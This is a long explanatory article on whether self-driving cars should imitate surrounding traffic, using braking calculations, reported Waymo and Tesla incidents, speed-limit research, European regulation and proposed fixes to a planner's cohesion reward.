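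To stop in time, the car needs a gap of $t_r+v/(2a)$ seconds. At this speed that is 3.1 seconds, about twice the gap in the example. A gap of 1.5 seconds is enough only at speeds up to 7 metres per second (25 km/h). In ordinary car-following, short gaps don't usually lead to a crash because the vehicle ahead normally needs some distance to stop as well, but an obstacle that appears from behind a swerving leader is already stationary.

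Drivers further ahead give an earlier warning, provided the car can see them. With three leaders 1.5 seconds apart, all swerving at the last moment at the same place, the car could wait for one, two or three swerves before it starts to react:

| Swerves seen before reacting | Distance left | Result with full braking |
|---|---|---|
| One | 135 m | Stops with about 41 m to spare |
| Two | 90 m | Hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s |
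| Three | 45 m | Hits the obstacle at about 26 m/s |

Waiting for agreement therefore uses up the room to stop. Each extra driver who swerves would strengthen the evidence of an obstacle if the drivers were independent, but waiting for each one takes another 45 metres. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, even reacting to the first swerve is slightly too late. The car has more room if the drivers swerve earlier. If they all start to move 50 metres before the obstacle, the car can stop in time, but only barely, even if it waits for the third swerve.

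Copying the swerve can avoid an obstacle that is too close to brake for. Moving 2 metres sideways, roughly enough to clear a stalled car, takes about one second at a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time, plus 6 metres if its software takes a fifth of a second to react. It can therefore get past an obstacle 45 metres away, whereas braking with the same reaction time would take 70 metres. This works only if the next lane is empty and the road has enough grip.

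The cohesion reward also avoids some of the reaction delay, because the car records where earlier drivers swerved and can react at the same spot. But since the penalty covers only the next step, the car arrives there at full speed. It would do better to slow down after the first swerve. If it brakes gently (2 metres per second squared) one second after the first driver swerves, and then brakes hard one second after the second driver does, it stops about 10 metres short of the obstacle. If the second driver goes straight on instead, the car has slowed by about 3 metres per second.

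## What has happened on the road when cars followed others, or failed to?

In 2018, in Culver City, California, a Tesla hit a parked fire truck after the car it was following changed lanes and left the truck directly ahead.

The crash supports copying, because the Tesla would have missed the truck if it had changed lanes too and the next lane was free. Pure car-following is weak in this situation because the follower may speed up once the leader has left the lane. The cohesion reward might not have helped either, because it needs at least two drivers, and the Tesla had only one unless it had also detected other cars going round the truck.

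Most of the later incidents that look like following involve Waymo. Its driverless taxis make over half a million trips a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

A car can go where another has just gone without following it. Following caused an incident only if the car behind would have acted differently had the car ahead acted differently. The official records mostly give places, times and Waymo's own explanation, so we have to infer from indirect evidence whether following was a cause.

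### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The street has two through lanes in each direction, with no divider between the two directions. An empty Waymo was approaching from the opposite direction.

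The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events partly from video. Its preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this order:

1. The Waymo stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it in the next lane. The Waymo, now stationary, sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
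3. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
4. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.
6. The car behind the Waymo drove past as well.

That makes six vehicles, and nobody crashed. The NTSB says the question and the first three passing cars both came after the Waymo stopped, but doesn't say which came first.

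In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson wrote for Reuters that other vehicles passed the bus, "which prompted the Waymo to ask" its question. (The sentence follows a mention of a separate incident on 14 January, but its details match the one on 12 January.) The NTSB doesn't make that causal claim on its page. The car may have sent the question simply because its cameras gave an uncertain reading of the lights.

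Shepardson's version is plausible, though, because passing cars are evidence about the signals. Suppose the software starts out 95% sure that the signals are active. Suppose also that 10% of drivers pass a bus with active signals, and 95% pass one without. By Bayes' rule, one passing car lowers the 95% to 67%, and a second lowers it to 17%. Asking a human would then be quite sensible. If half of all drivers on that street ignore school buses, three passing cars lower the figure only to 73%. (These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't said that its software reasons this way.)

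Whatever prompted the question, the car doesn't seem to have copied the traffic directly, since it stood still while four cars went by and set off only after the agent answered. A car with the cohesion reward might well have done worse. If the passing cars were moving at similar speeds, the reward would have favoured setting off before the agent answered.

Other drivers could still have influenced the agent's mistake, because someone who sees cars pass a bus on a video feed may conclude that its lights are off. The NTSB hasn't reported what the agent could see or why the answer was wrong, and it hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

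It's also unclear whether the driver behind the Waymo copied it. That driver may have been stopped for the bus and taken the Waymo's departure as a sign that it was safe to go. Or the Waymo may have been blocking the driver.

### Making way for the bus

Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, and in those cases the company gave a cause that has nothing to do with copying.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the regulator's investigation, the car first stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. The document mentions no other car passing the bus.

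Waymo explained the problem in its December 2025 recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The company had designed its cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

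This looks more like behavior that rewards for considering other drivers' interests would encourage than behavior the cohesion reward would encourage. Making way is usually considerate, but here the software put it ahead of staying stopped for children. The error also depended on a wrong prediction, since a bus loading passengers doesn't need anyone to clear its path.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that making way no longer took priority over waiting for a bus. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

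The violations continued after Waymo finished the update, and the Austin incident came eight weeks later. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents under review happened after it. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools had documented another six. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

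Either the update didn't fully remove the original fault, or there was more than one fault. A human gave the wrong answer in January, which suggests there was at least one other.

None of these counts shows how often other cars had already passed the bus. With that information, investigators could compare how often Waymos pass when other drivers do and when they don't. They would need to account for how visible each bus was, since both people and software might drive past one that is hard to see.

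### The closed road in San Francisco

The clearest published claim that Waymos followed one another comes from Waymo. At about 9:30 on a Tuesday night in April 2024, one of its cars was returning to a depot in San Francisco and came to a ramp onto Highway 101. A spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard that the car pulled over in an area blocked by cones, and that other vehicles, "both human and autonomously driven, followed the Waymo vehicle into the road closure".

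Six Waymos got stuck. The first could not reroute because its only other path was the freeway, which Waymo's cars then used only with a human driver. Waymo's roadside team cleared the lanes within 30 minutes.

"Followed" could mean only that the other cars arrived afterwards. They may have been heading for the same depot with the same ban on freeways, so each could have ended up among the cones without reacting to the first. Waymo also directed other cars to take different routes, which suggests that its ordinary routing would have sent more of them to the ramp. But the company had the cars' recordings when it chose the word, so it may have meant that the later cars did react to the first.

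The human drivers didn't share the Waymos' software or freeway restriction, so their behavior needs a separate explanation. A car standing beyond the cones could have made the closed road look open. But a person who posted a video on Reddit described waiting several minutes before people got out and moved cones and a construction sign so traffic could get through. Some drivers may have entered the closure because Waymos were blocking the road, rather than because they trusted one.

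### The flooded road in San Antonio

The official account of Waymo's flood incident does not mention a lead vehicle, although Australian drivers' accounts of crossing floodwater suggest that flooding is where one would most expect a car to follow another into trouble.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) says this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather, and reports no injuries. The water swept the car off the road, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

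The sensors worked here, but the planner responded wrongly. With this fault, it would make the same mistake on an empty road. If another vehicle had just crossed, the filing might not have mentioned it, but the stated fault is enough to explain what happened.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, restricted driving at times and places where they were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. CBS News reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. By October, according to Texas Public Radio, the company said it had fixed the issues, and it opened its San Antonio service to everyone with the app.

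The May pause covers incidents that the recall filing does not describe. Some of those cars could have been behind other vehicles, so the San Antonio case is not enough to conclude that none of them were following.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes, often several on the same day. The first three rows of this table come from the company's summer recall filing with NHTSA. The last two come from its November filing, as reported in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

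| Date in 2026 | Waymos | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Failed to recognise closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered roadworks marked with cones |

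Kelety (2026) reported for the Associated Press that three Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and these are presumably among the eight entries in autumn. CBS News places the closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The three cars on 9 November appear to be a separate group.

If so, 18 of the 24 entries happened on a day when at least two other Waymos did the same thing. Copying could produce such clusters, but so could a closure that stays in place all night and confuses one car after another. In the summer filing, Waymo said the Bay Area entries happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo didn't mention one car following another.

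The filing doesn't specify the other hazards. If they included nearby vehicles, the cars were reacting to traffic by avoiding it rather than following it. For example, a car could edge away from a merging truck and end up between the cones.

A passenger's account of one May incident fits that possibility but can't confirm it. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade said that lanes were merging and "cars were all over the place" as his Waymo approached. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and then the car sped up. It eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. With drivers moving in so many different ways, there would have been little common behaviour for a cohesion reward to favour.

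Kelety and CBS News don't report whether the three cars on US 101 followed one another, how far apart they were, or whether the second was close enough to detect the first. The cars ran the same company's software, so all three could easily have made the same mistake separately.

The order in which cars arrived would help show whether they followed one another. Suppose ten Waymos reach the same closure one after another, and seven enter while three stay out. If each decided separately, the three that stayed out could be anywhere in the line, which allows 120 possible orders. The seven are consecutive in only 4 of these, so there would be about a 3% chance of that happening by luck. Seven consecutive entries would therefore suggest that each car was reacting to the one before. They wouldn't prove it, because somebody might have knocked over a cone before the first of the seven arrived and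 stood it up again after the last.

Waymo could answer the question more directly by deleting the first car from the second car's recording and running the planner again. If the planner still enters the closure, the first car wasn't necessary for the second to go in. If it stays out, following becomes a serious explanation, although the engineers would have to check that the edit didn't also make the cones clearer than they were to the real car's sensors.

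Copying human drivers might well have prevented some of these entries, since most people presumably stayed in the open lanes.

### The police cars on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so debris could be removed. A Waymo came up behind the other cars and tried to get past.

In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes video filmed from the front row of the waiting traffic. The Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer then swerved a cruiser into the gap. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers had used their vehicles to block the car, and said that it eventually complied and stayed back with the traffic.

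"Complied" may overstate what the car did. A police cruiser was in the gap and the car had nowhere to go, so it could have stayed back without recognising that the police were in charge. The Highway Patrol had not been in contact with Waymo, and Waymo hadn't answered NBC Bay Area's questions when the broadcaster reported the incident.

On I-280, the other drivers were right, and the Waymo was wrong not to follow them. The cohesion reward would probably have kept it with the surrounding vehicles, since they had stopped or were barely moving. The reward's penalty has no upper limit, which is dangerous when a car is behind a parked truck but would have done no harm here.

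A rule against passing stopped traffic would also have kept the Waymo behind the other cars, but it would leave it stuck behind every stopped delivery van. A planner that treats stationary vehicles as obstacles has to look for ways round them, and that may be all the Waymo was doing. Human drivers can tell the cases apart because they recognise a police operation. Hogan writes that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed back because an officer swerving with lights on obviously didn't want drivers to race.

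In Austin, the cars driving past the Waymo were breaking the law, and it was right to wait. If Waymo's software had simply copied nearby traffic, it would have done better on I-280 and worse in Austin.

### The freeway ban and the November recalls

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Kelety reports that the department cited the closure on US 101 and the traffic break, along with similar incidents on 18 May, and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban doesn't cover ordinary streets.

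The department also acted because earlier fixes had failed. After the May incidents, Waymo had updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow down if the car might be in one. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June, but they were entering closures again by the autumn.

On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to keep them away from closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) notes that the three entries happened three days later, on 9 November. Waymo added more restrictions on 10 and 11 November and withdrew from freeways across the United States the following week.

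Waymo then filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a permanent fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The other recall concerns junctions where a person is directing traffic. According to Tiền Phong's account of the filing, a Waymo stopped correctly for a police officer's signal in May. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the road ahead cleared, the Waymo set off without permission and hit another vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

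Waymo concluded that its software didn't retain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Nobody has suggested that the car was following anyone. The steady flow of crossing traffic was a good sign that the officer was still holding everyone else back. A planner that used other drivers as evidence might have waited longer, although the evidence would have weakened as soon as the flow stopped. Waymo finished updating the cars for this fault on 6 November.

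California will consider lifting its ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. On 1 December, Texas Public Radio reported that Waymo had withdrawn from highways nationwide, and gave no date for a return.

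## Should a self-driving car break a traffic rule because everyone else does?

In fast traffic, Landolfi and Dragan's simulated car broke the speed limit because the cars around it did, which the researchers counted as an advantage. About half of the drivers in the AAA Foundation survey would probably agree, since they think keeping up with traffic is safer than obeying the limit. Tesla has asked European regulators to let its cars do something similar.

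If the limit on a freeway is 65 miles per hour and traffic is moving at 75, a self-driving car can stay at 65 or speed up to match the other cars.

### The case for keeping up

A car doing 65 in this traffic gets in people's way. If the cars in the next lane are two seconds apart, one passes it every 15 seconds, or 240 an hour. Drivers who come up behind it have to brake or change lanes, and some may get annoyed and pass too closely. A car doing 75 avoids nearly all of this.

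Hauer put the argument into mathematical form in 1971, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998). He worked out how often a car passes others or they pass it. In a simple version, with $k$ other cars per mile of road,

$$\text{passes per hour} = k \times \text{average of } |v - v_i|$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $v_i$ are the speeds of the others. The number is lowest when the car travels at the median speed. If the other speeds follow a bell curve around 75 with a standard deviation of 7.5, a car at 65 is involved in about 78% more passes than a car at 75. So is a car at 85, and Hauer wanted road-safety campaigns to warn about slow driving as well as fast.

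Most passes are harmless, though, so the formula can't show how many crashes the slower car would cause.

### The case for obeying the limit

A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. Since $(75/65)^2 \approx 1.33$, a car going 75 hits something with about a third more energy than one going 65.

When two cars brake from different speeds, the difference between their speeds grows. Suppose one car is going 65 miles per hour and another 75, and both drivers see an obstacle at the same distance, take one second to react and brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the slower car stops just in time, after 89 metres, the faster car is still going 41 miles per hour when it reaches the obstacle. In return, the faster car saves about two and a half minutes on a 20-mile trip.

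The Federal Highway Administration also cites a 1993 finding by Joksch that a driver's risk of death rises with the fourth power of the change in speed during the crash. If that change is proportional to the speed of travel, the risk is 77% higher at 75 than at 65.

A speeding car may also encourage others to speed. In the made-up model of contagion used earlier, a fifth of drivers would speed anyway, and copying raises the share to half. Replacing one car in ten with a self-driving car changes what the remaining human drivers do:

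| What the self-driving cars do | Share of human drivers who speed |
|---|---|
| Always obey the limit | 43% |
| Speed as often as the rest of the traffic | 50% |
| Always speed | 57% |

In this model, cars that only match the traffic don't make speeding more common, but they miss the chance to reduce it. It would be worse if every car based its speed on the other cars rather than the speed limit, because nothing would then keep traffic at 75 instead of 85.

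A company that sells cars that speed is also making a different kind of decision from a person who speeds on one road on one day. The company decides in advance for thousands of cars, on roads its engineers have never seen, and it had plenty of time to choose otherwise.

### Solomon's curve and its critics

Much of the evidence for keeping up with traffic goes back to a 1964 study by Solomon. He compared the speeds of 10,000 drivers involved in crashes on rural American highways with typical speeds on the same roads. Crash rates were lowest near the average speed and rose for both slower and faster drivers, forming a U-shaped curve. Cirillo found the same shape on interstate freeways in 1968. People still cite the curve to claim that driving 10 miles per hour slower than traffic makes a crash six times as likely, but a column in the Bainbridge Island Review, a local newspaper, calls that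 claim untrue.

The Federal Highway Administration describes two serious problems with these studies. The speeds of the crashed cars came from police, drivers and witnesses, whose estimates may have been wrong. Many of the slow cars were also probably turning, stopping or pulling out, while the researchers measured normal speeds away from junctions. So a driver who was hit from behind while slowing to turn left would count as evidence that slow driving is dangerous.

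The Research Triangle Institute tried to fix both problems in 1970 by using speed sensors in an Indiana highway and sending trained investigators to the crash scenes. Turning vehicles were involved in 44% of the crashes. When those crashes were excluded, the crash rate was almost the same for all cars within 15 miles per hour of the average speed, a range that includes a car doing 65 in traffic doing 75. The rate was about six times the norm for cars further from the average in either direction. But the study covered only 216 vehicles, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase in risk.

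Two Australian studies also found little danger in driving slower than others. In 1991, Fildes and colleagues secretly measured drivers' speeds, then stopped them and asked about past crashes. Faster drivers reported more crashes, but slower ones did not. In 1997, Kloeden and colleagues reconstructed more than 150 crashes on roads with a 60 km/h limit and found the lowest risk near or below the median speed. Nearly 25% of the cars in injury crashes were travelling faster than 72 km/h, compared with 2% of ordinary traffic.

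The evidence is mixed. Harkey and colleagues found a U-shaped curve again on American urban roads in 1990, even after leaving out crashes at junctions, though they still relied on police estimates of speed. Garber and Gadiraju reported in 1988 that crash rates rose as speeds varied more. But they pooled different types of road, and a road with many side turnings may have both more varied speeds and more crashes, whatever speed a given driver chooses. *Speed Variation, Absolute Speed and Their Contribution to Safety*, a 2001 review, concluded that Solomon's curve owed more to the conditions on his roads than to drivers' choice of speed.

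Some of the danger in Solomon's slow group may also have come from alcohol. In a study of night-time police stops that the Federal Highway Administration cites, 48% of drivers going more than 10 mph under the speed limit were over the legal alcohol limit, compared with 9% of those going at least 10 mph over. A self-driving car that drives at 65 to obey a 65 mph limit doesn't have that problem.

Speed differences can't account for most deaths in any case. In 1996, only 5% of fatal crashes involved two or more vehicles travelling in the same direction. (The share must be higher on freeways, which have no junctions and little oncoming traffic.)

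*Speed and Speed Management in Road Safety Policy* (2020), a collection of papers by European researchers, reports that people who drive well above the limit or too fast for the conditions have 12.8 times the normal risk of a crash. This newer figure doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't separate drivers who keep pace with speeding traffic from those who weave through it.

There is only weak evidence that driving 10 miles per hour slower than traffic is dangerous, but a car certainly carries more energy at 75 than at 65. The argument for keeping up is stronger when the gap is large. If traffic is doing 80 on a road with a limit of 55, a driverless car at 55 is well outside the flat part of the Indiana curve, and its best choice may be to take a different road.

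### What Waymo and Tesla do

When Waymo's driverless taxis started using Los Angeles freeways, the company said they would obey the posted speed limits, though that could change, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. One early passenger watched the speed closely and never saw it exceed 65 mph. The car mostly stayed in the right-hand lanes, where a slower vehicle causes the least trouble. He gave the ride a B-plus and wished it had gone faster. Waymo withdrew from freeways in November 2026, so the policy is on hold there.

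In the United States, Tesla lets customers choose among five modes of its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised): Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Just Auto describes them as ranging from driving under the speed limit to exceeding it most aggressively. The modes replaced a control that let drivers set their own margin over the limit. A writer at Electrek who got a speeding ticket wants the old control back, because a preset can't account for local enforcement or how much risk the driver will accept.

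Tesla also defended its system in September 2026 by releasing a study in which it said that its cars match the surrounding traffic and don't speed excessively, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). This is reassuring only if you already accept that matching the traffic is a good enough standard.

The Belgian group, Johanna.be, had tested a Tesla around Brussels that July. The car broke the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches and averaged 44 km/h on those, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. It often detected the 30 sign but displayed a limit of 50. That looks like a fault in applying the limit rather than copying other drivers, although the car went faster where traffic flowed freely.

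Tesla has also programmed its cars to break other traffic rules. In early 2022 it recalled about 54,000 cars to remove a function that let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The function worked only when the car detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby, which is when a human driver might excuse a rolling stop, but NHTSA still treated it as a safety defect.

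NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2025. It covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua report reposted in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the reported crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. The Xinhua report doesn't mention whether any of them had followed another car through the light. NHTSA doesn't seem to have closed the investigation or ordered a recall. A separate investigation, which it upgraded in March 2026, concerns poor visibility, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

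On 9 October 2026, NHTSA also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, 2026). The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and includes no reports of crashes. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*.

### May an automated car exceed the limit to keep up?

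European regulators have had to answer this question. On its *Article 39* page, Tesla applies for an exemption so that the car can drive at "the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic conditions", even above the detected speed limit.

In September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) asked the EU to reject two functions, Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed. Speed Offset lets the driver set a maximum speed that is a fixed percentage above the limit. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the maximum to the car's surroundings, which can include the speed of other vehicles.

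ETSC's legal case is stronger against Speed Offset than against Contextual Max Speed, for which it doesn't claim as clear a breach. According to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, UN Regulation 171 forbids driver-assistance systems from letting the driver set a default margin above the speed limit the system has determined. On Contextual Max Speed, ETSC accepts that a car may use road layout and markings to work out the limit, but argues that speeding cars don't show what the legal speed is. In Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026), ETSC complains that the function uses other drivers' offences to justify the car's own.

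RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system in April and originally allowed a margin of 50% for safety and traffic flow. On 3 November it approved a maximum of 10%, which resets to zero each time the car starts. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that Germany had obtained this cap from Tesla before backing approval across the EU. RDW says the other speed functions are now off by default but doesn't specify which functions it means. Drivers must also confirm any maximum above the displayed value, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

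Letting a car exceed the speed limit by up to 10% still allows 21% more kinetic energy than at the limit, and the margin depends on the car identifying the limit correctly. If a Tesla mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h one, a 10% margin allows it to drive at 55 km/h.

Tesla defends Speed Offset by saying that the human driver remains in control, InsideEVs reports, and Estonia approved the system for a similar reason. A driverless taxi company can't use this defence. Nobody on board has chosen the speed or can take over, so the choice to speed is entirely the company's.

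The EU could vote on Tesla's system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* notes that approval would oblige the European Commission to propose changes to Regulation 171. Those changes could extend Tesla's exemption to all manufacturers.

American law doesn't seem to give automated cars a special allowance for keeping up with traffic. California's 2018 regulations for driverless cars required manufacturers to certify that their cars would obey the traffic code except when breaking it was necessary to make the occupants or other road users safer. A company that wanted to use this general exception for speeding would need better evidence than Solomon's curve.

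### Rules that crowds rightly break

An exception for safety makes sense because obeying a rule can sometimes be dangerous. At roadworks where traffic has to straddle the lane markings, a car that stays between them may hit the cones or the car beside it. Drivers are right to straddle the line there, but driving past a stopped school bus, as in Austin, is wrong even if everyone does it.

The difference lies in what each rule is for:

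| Rule that others break | Purpose | What happens if the car joins in |
|---|---|---|
| Stay between the markings, at roadworks | Keep vehicles apart | They stay apart |
| Don't cross the centre line, when a stalled car blocks the lane | Prevent head-on collisions | Safe only if the car can see far enough ahead |
| Stop for a school bus | Protect children whom drivers may not see | The children lose that protection |
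| Stop fully at a stop sign | Give drivers time to look | The car saves a second or two and has less time to look |
| Keep to the speed limit | Leave room to stop and make crashes less severe | Fewer cars pass it, but it needs more room and hits harder |

A reasonable principle is that a car may break a rule when obeying it would defeat the rule's purpose or leave the car with no way forward, provided the car can check for itself that breaking the rule is safe. Seeing other drivers break the rule can prompt that check, but their number doesn't justify following them. Even a clear view doesn't justify passing a stopped school bus, because the rule protects children who step out from where no driver could see them, and waiting delays the car only briefly.

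Engineers could partly test this by asking whether the car would still break the rule if the other drivers weren't there. It would at the roadworks, because the cones would still be in the way, but it would have no reason to at the school bus. The test is harder to apply to speeding, because the other cars are the supposed danger, so removing them also removes the argument for speeding. That argument has to rest on the evidence about speed differences, which doesn't justify driving 10 miles per hour over the limit.

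A car can apply the principle only if it recognises the situation, and current cars often don't. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, attributes Waymo's trouble with closed lanes to details like a gap between two cones, which can confuse software that learns from examples (Clubic, *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*).

Engineers can't list every reason for a swerve, but the traffic code is long but finite, so they can decide for each rule what would justify breaking it. They will miss some exceptions, and a car that meets one may block a lane until somebody helps it. That is annoying, and it can be dangerous on a fast road, but beside a school bus it is much better than guessing that the other drivers have a good reason to break the rule.

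## How can a car use other drivers without inheriting their mistakes?

The easiest safeguards to add are changes to the cohesion formula itself, whose penalty for not copying has no upper limit.

### Repairing the formula

One repair is to add a small constant, here 0.01, to every variance before dividing by it. In the worked example, three cars swerve together by 0.30 with a variance of 0.0004, and going straight costs 225 points. With the constant, it costs

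$$\frac{0.30^2}{0.0004+0.01}\approx 8.7$$

With the constant, the penalty can't exceed 9, however closely these drivers agree. Without it, two identical cars would produce an infinite penalty, and shared software could multiply the penalty by a hundred. When the drivers disagree, the constant only lowers the penalty from 0.17 to 0.14.

The toy planner now makes the right choice in both scenes, which the original formula can't do. If its sensors miss the stalled car, staying in the lane has a penalty of 8.7 and swerving has a penalty of 4.5, so the planner swerves. Behind the parked truck, waiting has a penalty of 8.7 and pulling out in front of the oncoming car has a penalty of 104.5, so it waits.

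The drawback is that the car stops copying gentle movements. Even if the other drivers agree perfectly, they must shift by more than about 0.21 in one step before the penalty exceeds the 4.5 points for a swerve. Drivers who drift gradually onto the lane markings at roadworks may never move that fast.

The constant also limits each feature separately, but the formula adds up every feature in every group. A single feature that differs by 1, the largest expected movement, can still cost 100 points, as much as a collision. Engineers therefore need to cap the total penalty $P$ as well, for example with

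$$P_{\text{capped}}=\frac{C\,P}{C+P}$$

With $C=20$, a penalty of 225 becomes 18.4, and one of 90,000 stays just under 20. Cutting the penalty off at 20 would leave the planner without a slope to follow. $C$ should be higher than the penalty for a harmless swerve and lower than the penalty for a collision. If the penalty for leaving the planned route is 30, the cap also stops the car from following others off the highway.

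The remaining repair is to count independent leaders instead of cars. The program could multiply the penalty by $n/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the effective number of independent leaders after allowing for correlated errors. The table applies this factor to the penalty with the constant but without the cap.

| Leaders who swerve together | Independent drivers they are worth | Weight | Penalty for going straight |
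|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Three people with unrelated errors | 3 | 0.60 | 5.2 |
| Three people with a correlation of 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.48 | 4.2 |
| Twenty cars with the same software and a correlation of 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.36 | 3.1 |

With the weighting, twenty cars from one fleet count for little more than one person, as intended. But if the three people have partly copied one another, the penalty falls below 4.5, and the self-driving car stays in its lane and hits the stalled car. Engineers would have to estimate the correlation from recordings of traffic, and a small error in that estimate could determine whether the car crashes.

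Each repair weakens the car's tendency to follow other drivers, so together the repairs can remove the benefit of following. With the constant, the cap and the weighting all in place, three independent drivers produce a penalty of only 4.1, and the toy planner crashes again. Raising $\beta$, the weight of the whole penalty, from 1 to 1.5 brings the penalty back up to 5.6. Raising $\beta$ is fairly safe if engineers apply the cap last, because the penalty then can't exceed 20.

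The numbers here come from the toy planner, and nobody seems to have tested the repairs in a realistic simulator.

### Rules that following cannot outweigh

Capping the reward for following other drivers works only if the penalty for every serious danger is larger than the cap. If the collision penalty rises smoothly as the car nears an obstacle, a 20-point reward for following could still make the car go closer to the obstacle than it otherwise would.

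The same weakness affects traffic rules that engineers write as penalties. *Integrated Behavior Planning and Motion Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner whose penalty rises steeply as the car approaches a solid lane marking but, with the paper's settings, stops rising at about 9,956 points. The planner has no term for copying other drivers. If someone added the original cohesion penalty, three drivers who agreed closely enough to produce 90,000 points would make the car cross the line.

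Making the rule a hard constraint prevents this but can cause other problems. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier system that treated red lights as hard constraints and braked suddenly near junctions.

A rulebook ranks the rules instead of adding up their penalties. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed the method for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. Each rule measures how badly a plan violates it. If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two plans on the most important rule first and moves down the list only if they tie. Behind the parked truck, a rulebook with a rule for copying might look like this:

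| Rule, most important first | Wait | Pull out |
|---|---|---|
| Don't collide | 0 | 1 |
| Stay out of the oncoming lane | 0 | 1 |
| Match nearby drivers | 90,000 | 0 |

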